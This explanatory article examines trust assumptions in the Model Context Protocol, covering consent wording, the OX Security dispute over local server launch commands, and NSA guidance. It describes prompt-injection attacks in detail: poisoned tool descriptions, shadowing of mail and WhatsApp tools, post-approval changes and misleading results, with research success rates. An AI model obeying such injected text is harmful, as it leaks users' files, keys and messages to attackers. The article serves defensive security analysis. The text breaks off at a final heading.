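# Trust models for AI agents and third-party tools: the assumptions that servers are benign and hosts enforce oversight, and how to relax them

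## How AI agents use third-party tools, and what a trust model is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model only reads and produces text, so it needs tools to look up a flight, edit a file or send a message. Tools are functions that other software runs when the model's output calls for them. The companies that build agents write some of these tools, but they cannot write one for every database, calendar and mailbox, so many agents also accept tools from third parties. Users of these agents rely on code and text from people who may be unknown to both them and the agent's maker.

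The main standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it as an open standard in November 2024. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it there because every new data source needed its own custom connector. With a shared protocol, a mail company can write one server that any compatible application can use.

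In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI. By then there were more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). When a major revision came out on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. The number of servers matters more for trust. Claude's own directory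 lists a little over 950 of them, so most public servers are outside it.

The Agentic AI Foundation has since pointed out that the protocol was originally designed for one application talking to one program on the same machine. That may help to explain why trust received so little attention at first, since people have usually chosen the programs they start on their own computers. In its May 2026 guidance document, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) concluded that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model.

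### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It contains the language model or calls it over the network, and the protocol's designers expect the host to ask the user for consent. A server is a program that offers tools and data to the host. A client is a connector inside the host that uses the protocol to communicate with one server. A host with five servers therefore runs five clients, and the servers are not directly connected to each other.

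An assistant might have three such connections. The first is to a mail server, meaning an MCP server, run by the mail provider, that gives access to the user's mailbox. Its tools search, read and send messages, and the mailbox holds private correspondence. The second is to a file server, a program on the user's own machine that reads and writes files in the documents folder. The third is to a weather server by an unknown author, which the user found in a public list. Its only tool returns the current weather for a place. The author offers the server both as a package to run locally and as a hosted service.

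### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the user asks this assistant about the weather in San Francisco. Before the question arrives, each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with an entry for every tool it offers. In the weather example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview, the entry has four main parts: a name (`weather_current`), a display title, a prose description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the arguments. The location is required and the units are optional, with metric as the default. The host then merges the entries from all its servers into one registry that the model can use. Hosts with many servers can load the entries gradually, but the mail, file and weather tools still appear to the model as items on a single list.

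The model reads the question together with the tool entries and produces a piece of structured text that names `weather_current` and fills in the arguments. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet. The host intercepts this text, and at this point it can show the user the proposed call and wait for approval. If the call goes ahead, the host hands it to the client for the weather server, which sends a message like this one (some compulsory metadata left out):

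```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "weather_current",
            "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco",
                          "units": "imperial"}}}
```

Until the July 2026 revision, a client had to open a session with a remote server before it could send such a message, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Each request is now self-contained, so the client doesn't need to open a session first.

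The protocol doesn't show the host how the server produces its result. The server might query a weather service, make the number up, or do something unrelated in the meantime. It returns a tool result, which is a list of content items that can include text and images. The host adds the result to the conversation, the model reads it, and the user gets an answer in a sentence or two. The server can also change its tools during the conversation and notify the client, and the host will typically fetch the new list and pass it to the model.

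### Why the model can mistake data for instructions

In that exchange, the model received text from the weather server's author twice, once in the tool description and once in the result. Both entered the model's context, which is the text it reads before producing its next output. The context also contains the user's question and the host's standing instructions. Hosts label these parts, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a tool's. But the labels work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them. If a sentence in a weather report reads like an order, nothing in the context itself stops the model from following it.

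Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. For example, the weather server could return the temperature followed by an instruction to search the mailbox for password resets and include the newest one in the next weather request. A model that complies will call the mail server's search tool with the user's full authority, then put the text of a private message into the location field of a second weather call. The message reaches the weather server through the model, even though the two servers never connect and the mail server works as intended. The NSA makes the general point that servers with no direct connection to one another can still receive information that the client shares too freely.

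People other than the weather tool's author can also write into this context. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an email, and when the assistant reads it, even a benign mail server will deliver the stranger's text to the model. Vetting the server reveals something about its code but little about the text that passes through it. For this reason, the NSA advises organisations to treat every tool output as untrusted input to the next step, even when they have vetted the tool.

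### Local and remote servers

A local server is a program that the host starts on the user's machine and exchanges messages with over standard input and output ("stdio"), the plain text channels that operating systems give every program. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and takes requests over HTTP, usually from many clients at once. The messages have the same format either way, so the model receives much the same input. But local and remote servers differ in how much they can do without the model's involvement.

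If the user installs the weather package locally without confining it, its code will normally run with the user's own permissions. The code can then open the documents folder directly, without tricking a model into doing so. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox (an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits a program's files, network and processes). Anyone who wants to run a local server with reduced privileges has to isolate it themselves.

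The hosted version of the same weather server lacks that access. It receives only what the client sends, which should be little more than a place name. But the user cannot inspect its code, and its author can change its behaviour between calls without changing anything on the user's machine.

The NSA recommends using a local server whenever private data is involved, to reduce the risk of a leak. This is sensible when an organisation has audited the server's code, because the data stays on the organisation's own machines. But it could easily make matters worse when the package comes from an unknown developer, whose code then runs on the same machines as the data.

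### Threat models and trusted components

Security engineers use a threat model to state what needs protection, who may attack, what the attackers can do, and which components the designers assume will work as intended. For the three-server assistant, the things to protect would include the secrecy of the mailbox, the integrity of the files, and the user's control over what is sent under their name. Possible attackers include the weather server's author, who can write tool descriptions and results and can also run code if the server is local. They also include anyone who can email the user, though an email sender can only supply text.

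A trust model is the part of a threat model that lists the components assumed to behave as intended and states what the design relies on each one to do. It also identifies the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass between components that warrant different degrees of trust. In the example, one boundary is between the host and each server. Another, which is easier to overlook, is between the mail server and the people whose messages it carries. The NSA recommends placing agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls.

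In this field, a component is called "trusted" if its misbehaviour would break the security goal, whether or not it deserves the trust. It is "trustworthy" if there is good reason to expect it to behave. Components often have one property without the other. A user who runs the weather package without restrictions is trusting its author with every file in the documents folder, while knowing nothing about that author. A carefully audited weather service that can reach nothing of value is trustworthy but hardly trusted. A designer who is uneasy about a component can therefore look for better evidence about it or make the system depend on it less.

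Trust also runs from server to host. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes the relationship as asymmetric. The host trusts the server to keep its tools' effects within their proper scope, while the server trusts that the arguments it receives come from an authorised host that has vetted them. Syed writes that both assumptions often fail in practice. The evidence for "often" comes from public bug reports and other people's research, since the document is one person's working draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and Syed tested the accompanying scanner on purpose-built fixtures. The reasoning about arguments does not depend on that evidence, because a language model writes them and the mail server cannot detect whether a request to send a message began with the user or with a line in a weather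 report.

### The two assumptions

As MCP is commonly used, its safety depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that servers are benign, meaning that every connected server describes its tools honestly, returns results without hidden instructions and does only what it has described. The second is that hosts enforce oversight, meaning that the host application gets the user's informed consent before the model acts and blocks anything the user has not approved.

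The assumptions that servers are benign and that hosts enforce oversight are both readings of how the protocol's designers divided the work. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements, and says that servers "must respect security constraints". According to the protocol's specification, the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles. The specification also says that implementors should distrust descriptions of tool behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. This narrows the first assumption but leaves open how to decide which servers to trust.

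How much we rely on the second assumption depends on whether the first holds. If the weather server is benign, the host's oversight still has to catch hostile emails and the model's own mistakes. If the server is malicious and remote, that oversight is the main protection against its author gaining access to the mailbox. If it is malicious and local, much of the danger bypasses the host, because consent dialogs cover only the calls that the model makes, and the server's code can open the user's files without triggering one.

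## What the protocol asks for and what it enforces

The specification covers trust mainly in a short section of its overview, headed "Security and Trust & Safety", which sets out principles of user consent, data privacy and tool safety. Users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Hosts must obtain consent before they expose a user's data to a server, and again before they invoke any tool. If the host of the three-server assistant followed these principles strictly, it would ask the user before every weather lookup.

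### The wording on consent

Each "must" in those principles is in lower case. At the top of the same overview, the Model Context Protocol maintainers define words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY by reference to an internet standard, and apply the definitions "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". Under that standard, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks something that a developer may leave out for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. Lower-case words keep their ordinary English meaning, so "hosts must obtain explicit user consent" is still an instruction, but a host that never asks for consent breaks none of the document's formally defined requirements.

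The next paragraph of the overview states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It therefore recommends, with a capitalized SHOULD, that implementors build robust consent and authorization flows, document the security implications, implement access controls, follow good security practice and consider privacy.

The admission is accurate because a protocol fixes the format and order of messages between client and server, while the user gives consent inside the host before any message is sent. The host sends the same `tools/call` request whether or not it has asked the user, so the weather server cannot tell the difference. An extra field recording the user's approval would prove little, since the host would fill it in.

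The revision of 28 July 2026 changed much of the protocol but apparently not this wording. The Model Context Protocol draft for that revision keeps the November 2025 principles on consent, privacy and tools, along with the rule about capitals and the admission. The maintainers' list of changes for the final version has no entry on any of them.

The draft overview of the Model Context Protocol omits one principle from the November 2025 version. That principle covered sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. Users had to approve each sampling request explicitly, and they were to control the prompt and how much of the result the server could see. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July, but it will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement.

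Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the final specification, also covers human approval, which it recommends (SHOULD) but does not require. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". A later list of security considerations narrows the prompts to "sensitive operations" and leaves each client's developers to decide which operations count. The protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

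A host can therefore conform whether it asks the user to approve every call or only outgoing mail. It can also conform without asking for any approval, if its developers think they have a good enough reason. This flexibility is useful because an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, and a user who must approve every weather lookup may soon stop reading the prompts.

### Four grades and a test

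Users can rely on some of these clauses much more than on others, and four grades help to tell them apart:

- A **stated principle** is a security property that a document asks for without a capitalised keyword or any mechanism to guarantee it. The lower-case rule on consent is an example.
- A **recommendation** has a capitalised SHOULD. Developers are expected to weigh it, but they may decide against it.
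- A **binding requirement** has a capitalised MUST or MUST NOT. Software that ignores it does not conform to the specification, though nothing in the protocol stops such software from running.
- An **enforced control** is a mechanism that keeps the property true even against a dishonest server and a misled model.

A control is enforced if the property it protects would still hold when the server's author lied and the model acted on the lie. One design principle in the Model Context Protocol architecture text is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. A dishonest weather server cannot break this rule alone, because its client connects to no other server and the conversation history stays with the host. But the protection fails if the model acts on the lie and sends the server a private email through the location field, as in the earlier example,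 even though the connections stay separate.

The test assumes that the host's own code and the operating system can be trusted. If a host refuses to send any call until the user clicks a button, and the model cannot click it, that host enforces the control even though the specification only recommends it. Because a clause's grade depends on its text and its enforcement depends on the particular software, anyone assessing an agent has to examine both. The button enforces only a click, but the principle also requires users to understand what they are approving, which no mechanism can guarantee.

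The table below grades eight clauses from the overview, the chapters on tools and transports, and a companion document on security best practices. In that document, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe known attacks and countermeasures.

| Clause | Grade in the text | Does it hold if the server's author lies and the model acts on the lie? |
|---|---|---|
| The host obtains the user's consent before any tool call | Stated principle (lower-case "must") | Only if the host's code blocks each call until the user approves it |
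| The client runs local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges | Recommendation (SHOULD) | Yes, within the limits that the sandbox sets |
| The client treats tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Binding requirement (MUST) | No; the clause leaves open which servers to trust and what to do with the annotations |
| A client with one-click installation shows the full launch command and waits for approval | Binding requirement (MUST) | Yes for the display and the wait, but neither limits the program after it starts |
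| The server sanitises its tool outputs | Binding requirement (MUST) | No; a dishonest author can leave this out |
| The server rejects access tokens meant for other services | Binding requirement (MUST NOT accept them) | Yes at an honest server, whatever other servers do; no at a dishonest one |
| The client rejects authorization links that are not ordinary web addresses | Binding requirement (MUST) | Yes; the client checks each link itself |
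| The server sends no requests of its own | Binding requirement (MUST NOT) | Yes, if the client ignores any that arrive |

Tool annotations are optional properties that a server uses to describe a tool's behaviour. A client could satisfy the MUST clause by ignoring all of them, but the model would still read the tool's ordinary description, which the clause does not mention.

The rule on launch commands is more concrete. The client must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that the command will run code on the user's system, and let the user cancel. This should stop a web link from installing a server unnoticed. But the rule applies only to clients that offer one-click installation, and a harmless-looking command can still start a malicious package.

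The last row reflects a change made in July. Before then, servers could send requests to clients, for example to ask for sampling. The maintainers' final text on transports allows clients to send requests and notifications, and servers to send responses and notifications: "No other message direction exists" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs more information from the user now has to ask for it in its reply to a call, and the client decides whether to retry the call with an answer. A client can enforce the ban on server requests on its own by having no code that acts on them.

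The clauses that most clearly pass the test are those a client can check mechanically, for example by confirming that a link begins with "https". Honesty is much harder to check. A client can confirm that a weather report is valid text in the right format, but has no comparable way to confirm that the report contains no hidden instructions.

The chapter on tools also sets its strictest requirements for servers, which users may have least reason to trust. Model Context Protocol servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, and SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model. The server requirements make an honest server harder for outsiders to exploit. Only the client's measures can help against a malicious weather server, and client developers may leave them out.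 The maintainers recommend showing inputs to prevent data theft, and doing so would have given the user a chance to notice an email in the location field.

### Local servers and the security policy

For a local server, rules about messages cover only a small part of the danger. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client launches the server as a subprocess (a program that another program starts) and exchanges lines of text with it. The server MUST NOT write anything to its standard output that isn't a valid MCP message, and a matching rule applies to the client. The document also has rules for cancelling requests, shutting the server down and restarting it after a crash, but none on which files the process may open, which network addresses it may contact, or whether anyone should check the command that starts it.

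In the project's security policy, the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that both ends of a stdio connection may run with equivalent privileges, and the SDK does not defend either against the other. A malicious server can already run its own code, and a malicious client fully controls the server process it started.

This affects which bugs the maintainers treat as vulnerabilities. If a local server can only crash or hang its client, they want an ordinary bug report. The same flaw counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the code through a remote connection or use the flaw to escape a sandbox. Authentication bypasses, token leaks and injection bugs in the official SDKs also count.

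This classification of the crashes is reasonable, because an attacker who can already read every file in the documents folder gains little from crashing the host. But this reasoning applies only after someone has decided to run the server. It does not help the user make that decision or reduce the damage if the decision is wrong.

Sandboxing would do the most to contain a malicious local package, but a conforming client can omit it. The maintainers write in their best practices that clients SHOULD start local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let users grant more where needed, such as access to a particular directory.

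### The dispute with OX Security

This boundary became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published by a security software vendor, describes the way MCP's official SDKs start local servers as a critical flaw in the protocol's architecture. Anthropic disagreed with that description, though the two sides largely agree on how the software works.

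The first premise concerns the launch. A host finds the command for a local server in its configuration, which might contain an entry like this for the weather package:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "weather": {"command": "npx",
              "args": ["-y", "example-weather-server"]}}}
```

`npx` is a utility that downloads a package, if necessary, and runs it. The SDK passes the command and its arguments to the operating system, which starts the program with the user's permissions. The client tries to exchange MCP messages with the program only after it has started. The SDK does not check beforehand that the command is meant to start an MCP server. If someone has replaced the entry with a command that deletes files, the client will report a failed connection, but only after the command has run. According to OX, Anthropic confirmed that the SDKs work this way by design.

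OX's second premise is that people who should have no say over this command can often change it. Its researchers describe four routes:

- Some AI applications have web interfaces in which a visitor can add a server and supply its launch command.
- Others restrict the permitted commands, but OX found ways around the restrictions, for example in the agent-building tool Flowise.
- In some code editors, a prompt injection can lead to a command running on the user's machine.
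- Public directories of servers can distribute a malicious entry to anyone who installs from them.

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, is a severe example of the first route. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that LangFlow's MCP configuration panel required no login and that researchers found over 915 installations open to the internet. Anyone could request a session token, submit a launch command and take over the machine. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* extends the warning to any public server with a public user interface, which is too broad because such an interface creates this risk only if it lets visitors influence a launch command.

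There is good evidence that such routes exist. OX Security reports running commands on six live production platforms and making more than 30 disclosures. It lists ten affected products, three of which had patches when it published the list. Its estimates of total exposure are much less certain: more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure includes software whose configuration no outsider can change, so it is a poor measure of how many people are at risk. OX also has a commercial interest, because its products now detect this pattern.

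The third premise is that the remedy belongs in the SDKs. OX argues that developers who build on them unknowingly inherit the exposure, and that one change by Anthropic would protect every downstream project. It proposes either an allowlist of permitted commands or "manifest-only execution", under which the SDK would presumably start only servers listed in a prepared file.

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the architecture and called the behaviour "expected". OX reports that Anthropic considers the stdio design a secure default and holds developers responsible for sanitising its input. The protocol's best practices are broadly consistent with this. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write that the stdio transport "is not inherently vulnerable", but they also list a malicious startup command in a client's configuration as a known attack. They recommend that clients highlight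 dangerous commands, such as those containing `sudo` or `rm -rf`. Both sides recognise the danger and some of the same checks, but they disagree about whether the SDK should perform the checks by default or leave them to each application's developers.

Penligent, another security vendor, mainly blames the applications. Developer tools have started subprocesses for decades, and the design becomes dangerous when a product lets a user, a web request, a model or a marketplace choose which subprocess to start. OX's own list largely supports this view. All ten entries are for products built with MCP, and none is for an SDK. The attacker enters through a web interface in six of them. An application that lets an anonymous visitor choose a program to run would be unsafe with any library.

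That does not make the SDK's default a good one. If more than 30 disclosures trace back to the same pattern, the library's designers have a reason to make the mistake harder, even if each application's developers are at fault for making it. OX has the stronger argument here, though its allowlist looks like a weak remedy. Upsonic, one of the products OX lists, already had an allowlist, and OX bypassed it through the arguments to `npx` and the related tool `npm`. Because `npx` runs whatever package its arguments name, an allowlist that includes it permits almost anything, but excluding it would break many ordinary installations.

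Manifest-only execution would probably do more. If neither the visitor nor the model could edit the manifest, text from a web form could no longer become a launch command, and a misled model could not introduce one. It could pass the enforcement test against those attackers, but the servers named in the manifest would still run with the user's full permissions.

For the same reason, neither remedy would do much about malicious packages in directories. OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories, and nine published it, without any security review according to bdtechtalks. A user who installs a malicious package from such a directory has chosen to run it, and its launch command may look normal, so checking the command cannot replace checking the package or running it in a sandbox.

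Responsibility is hardest to assign for the code editor Windsurf. OX says that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI were vulnerable too, but Windsurf was the only one in which the attack needed no action from the user. Under Anthropic's rule, this is still the application's fault, because its developers allowed untrusted text to influence what the editor ran. But the specification's requirement to show the launch command applies to one-click configuration, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the MUST does not apply when a model writes the configuration entry without a click.

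### What the NSA found undefined

The NSA's May 2026 guidance quotes the maintainers' admission about enforcement and identifies a wider set of gaps that the specification leaves to implementors. The protocol does not define how to associate a session with an identity, and authorization is optional. Clients and servers have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, such as permission to read records but not delete them. The core text also lacks rules for refreshing and revoking access tokens.

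The most serious gap in user consent is that a server can change after the user approves it. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval. If the user accepts the weather server on Monday because it only looks up forecasts, that approval may still stand on Friday, when the server also offers a tool for reading files. Under the July text on tools, servers SHOULD notify subscribed clients when their list of tools changes. A dishonest server author can withhold the notice, and even when a notice arrives, the text does not require anyone to ask the user again.

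Two other gaps would make an attack harder to detect or reconstruct. The specification has only basic guidance on logging, and the NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record very little. An investigator may then be unable to tell which tool result preceded an unwanted email. The protocol also relies on the underlying connection's encryption to protect messages in transit, but it cannot verify that this encryption is present and has no integrity check of its own. The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures and expiry times to sensitive messages. A signature would show who sent a message and that nobody had altered it, but a malicious weather server could still sign false reports.

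The agency concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". This is a fair description of the consent rules. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, also leaves user accounts and audit logs to the people who build websites. But an MCP host lets a language model choose the requests, often after the model has read text from strangers, so an omission by the host's developers can be unusually harmful.

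Part of the NSA's assessment is also out of date. It refers to the November 2025 revision and criticises an arrangement that let servers make requests of clients, but the July revision removed that arrangement. The Model Context Protocol maintainers also added binding rules on authorization, including one that forbids clients from reusing credentials with a different authorization server. Their list of changes contains nothing on renewed approval, the exchange of roles or signed messages.

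Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. This is plausible for sessions. Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the client sends it back with later requests. Under the Model Context Protocol best practices, a server MUST NOT treat possession of that identifier as proof of who the caller is, so its developers have to write a separate check. The trade publication SecurityWeek similarly reports that servers built on the new version have a larger attack surface, although the protocol itself has not become more vulnerable. For example, a single request that takes little computation to send can start a long-running task that ties up a server's processor or memory. The revision did not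 change who is responsible for user consent, which was already left to the host's developers.

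## The first assumption: servers are benign

The assumption that servers are benign combines four claims, and a server can satisfy some of them while failing others:

- The server describes itself honestly. Its tool descriptions are accurate and contain no hidden instructions.
- It does only what it describes. The weather server looks up forecasts and does not also copy the documents folder.
- It stays that way. Its descriptions and code are as safe next month as they were when the user approved them.
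- It does not pass on hostile content from other people.

Each claim needs its own evidence. An expert who reads the weather server's code can confirm that it only looks up forecasts, but that review is weak evidence about next month's version. No mail server's developer could honestly promise to keep out hostile content, because the server is meant to deliver text that strangers wrote.

### Who can make each claim fail

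| Who causes the failure | What they control | Claim that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious author | The descriptions, results and code | The server describes itself honestly, or does only what it describes |
| A careless author | The same things, but without intending harm | The server does only what it describes, because others can exploit a flaw |
| Someone who later takes over an honest server | Often everything the author controlled | The server stays that way |
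| An outsider who writes into the data | Some of the text that an honest server returns | The server does not pass on hostile content |

Malicious server authors exist outside laboratories, as the fake crypto-exchange servers of 2026 showed. Careless authors can also give attackers an opening. For example, Anthropic's own Slack server, which the company no longer maintains, could leak data through link previews, according to Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*. Slack visits a link in a new message to build the preview, so a misled model could put private text in the link's address, and Slack would send that text to whoever ran the linked site.

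OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a similar lapse in a WhatsApp server. Before version 0.2.1, part of the server accepted requests on the user's machine without checking who had sent them. An attacker who already had some access to the machine could use this flaw to send messages or extract files. The server could therefore do much more than its author had intended, even though its description was not deceptive.

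An outsider has the least access of the four and probably the easiest task, since sending the user an email can be enough.

### Skills, extensions and remote agents

The four claims also apply to other things that third parties supply to agents, such as skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A command to read private files looks out of place in a tool description, but it stands out less in a skill, which consists largely of commands. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether each command serves the skill's declared purpose. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, places malicious skills in the same taxonomy as tool poisoning. Someone can also alter a harmless skill after its author has published it.

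Honest skills can also expose an agent to hostile content. In Snyk's *whatsapp-mcp* (2026), an automated audit rated a skill for reading WhatsApp chats as a medium risk because the agent would read other people's messages and might follow instructions in them. The audit found no other issues. Any skill for reading messages would presumably get the same warning, so the rating reflects the task more than the skill's author.

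A host extension adds features to the host application. Some extensions only package a local server, in which case the claims apply to that server. But if an extension's code runs inside the host, a malicious author may be able to read the whole conversation or interfere with the consent dialogs, so it matters even more that the extension does only what its author describes.

A remote agent is an AI agent, running elsewhere, that the host's model can call much like a tool. For example, a coding agent might ask a database agent how a database is organised (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*). It is hard to verify that a remote agent does only what its description says it does, because a model chooses its steps and even the agent's author may be unable to predict them. The agent may also read text from people and tools unknown to the user. If that text misleads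 the agent, the host can receive the result as an ordinary answer.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs. Invariant wrote a tool that added two numbers and also took a text argument with no obvious purpose. The tool's description contained a hidden instruction to read private files first and put their contents in that argument. The researchers connected the tool to the code editor Cursor and asked for a sum. The agent read the user's configuration file and SSH keys, which can give access to other computers, and sent them to the malicious server along with the two numbers.

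A model cannot ignore all instructions in tool descriptions, because honest authors put them there too. The weather server's author might write that a location must include the country, or that the model should first call another tool to find the nearest weather station. A model that follows such instructions carefully will use tools better, but it will also be more likely to follow malicious instructions in a poisoned description.

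An injection's success also depends on where it appears. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved injections that other researchers had written for tool results into tool descriptions. Only 0.1% of them worked on Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, compared with 41.8% of the attacks written for descriptions. According to Wang and colleagues, the moved injections probably failed because they contained only an action. A description enters the context before the user has asked for anything, so an effective injection there also needs to specify when the model should act and give a plausible reason.

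That condition can make an attack very selective. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the model forwards the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types a phrase they are likely to use eventually, such as "thank you". Inspecting descriptions one at a time may miss such instructions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a critique of security evaluations for MCP, mentions an attack called ShareLock that is spread across several descriptions.

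### How one server can influence calls to another

A malicious author can cause harm even if nobody uses the malicious tool. Suppose the weather tool's description contains a false rule that all outgoing mail must go through a particular address for technical reasons. The user never asks about the weather, but later asks the assistant to email a contract to a colleague. The model has the descriptions of both the weather and mail tools in its context, so it applies the false rule and enters the attacker's address as the recipient. The mail server sends the contract there, as requested. The weather server receives no call and no data, so a log of its traffic would contain nothing unusual after its list of tools.

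The assistant has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. The weather server's author cannot access the mailbox but does not need to, because the assistant can.

Invariant Labs calls this technique "shadowing" and demonstrated it most fully in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected Cursor to a genuine WhatsApp server and a hostile server whose only tool supplied a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless at installation, but the second time the hostile server started, it supplied a new description with false rules about sending WhatsApp messages. When the user next sent a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and attached the chat history it had already loaded.

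The hostile tool never ran, and the stolen messages left through WhatsApp itself. As Invariant Labs points out, sandboxing the hostile server would not have stopped the attack, which depended only on the model following the tool's description. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number, and most of the text ran past the edge of the visible field.

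A second experiment used no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was somewhat harder, since the text from the first experiment worked only after the researchers adapted it to the format of a message list. They suggest that developers may have trained models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

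Invariant reported no success rate for either experiment and was promoting its own security products at the time. The demonstrations show that both attacks could work on a popular host in April 2025, but not how often they would succeed.

### Misleading results

Tool results give a malicious author another chance to influence the model, this time during a task. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight-booking tool whose result contains an instruction to book a particular hotel as well. In another example, a tool saves a private memo correctly, then returns text that leads the model to email the memo to an outsider.

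A result can also mislead without containing any instruction. An investment tool might provide sound analysis for months and then recommend a share that its author wants people to buy. The user receives this advice through an assistant they trust. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results would not help, because this result contains none. The weather server could likewise report clear skies before a storm, and few users connect a second weather server to check the first.

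### Changes after approval

A post-approval change, or "rug pull", is a change in a server's description or behaviour after the user has approved the server. A remote server's author can make one at any time, and a local server can change through an update. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out that some launch commands fetch the latest version of a package every time the host starts, so even a careful user may run code they never inspected.

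The hostile program in Invariant's WhatsApp attack contained both descriptions from the beginning, so the attack needed no update and comparing package versions would have revealed no change. Some hosts showed users the original description but, according to Invariant, did not notify them when it changed.

Someone other than the author can make the change. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines a version of this problem on the web, where a page can offer tools directly to a visiting agent. The page's owner may be honest, but many pages load scripts from other companies. In tests with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compromised scripts modified the list of tools the agent received.

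*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared new hostile tools with familiar tools whose descriptions an attacker had altered. The study tested eight older models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked for physical traces of each attack, such as a new file. Attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time through new tools and 95.2% through altered ones. Liu and colleagues think models scrutinise familiar tools less. But the attacks also used different pretexts, compulsory conditions in the new tools and routine maintenance in the altered ones, so the wording could explain some of the difference.

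### Twelve classes of attack

Zhao, Liu and colleagues sorted their attacks into twelve classes by the part of the server that a malicious author can abuse. Three classes concern the server as a whole: its name and description, its launch configuration, and the code that runs when it starts. The other nine concern the description, code and output of each of the three things a server can offer, which are tools, resources (data for the conversation) and prompts (ready-made requests for the user to choose).

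The researchers built one malicious server for each class and tested them on Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple host made with the open-source framework fast-agent. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all current in 2025. They ran most attacks 15 times on each available combination of host and model.

Six of the twelve attacks succeeded every time. Five of them relied on an unsafe launch configuration or undisclosed code, neither of which the hosts checked. A model cannot refuse code that runs when the server starts, so these five results mainly show that the hosts lacked a control. The sixth was the attack through tool results, which the hosts passed to the model unfiltered.

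Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, but the host made a large difference. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded every time in the fast-agent host and never in Cursor. Giving fast-agent Cursor's standing instructions cut the success rate from 100% to 6.7%, or one trial in 15. Wording that the host's developers control can therefore help a great deal, provided the model follows it. The study tested only one server per class, so a poisoned description written by someone else might have done better or worse.

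The same team generated 120 malicious servers to test two scanners. Invariant's mcp-scan flagged only four. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of ten with poisoned tool descriptions and two of ten with misleading results. Mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it, so malicious start-up code would run before the scan finished.

### A weather server that steals a bank balance

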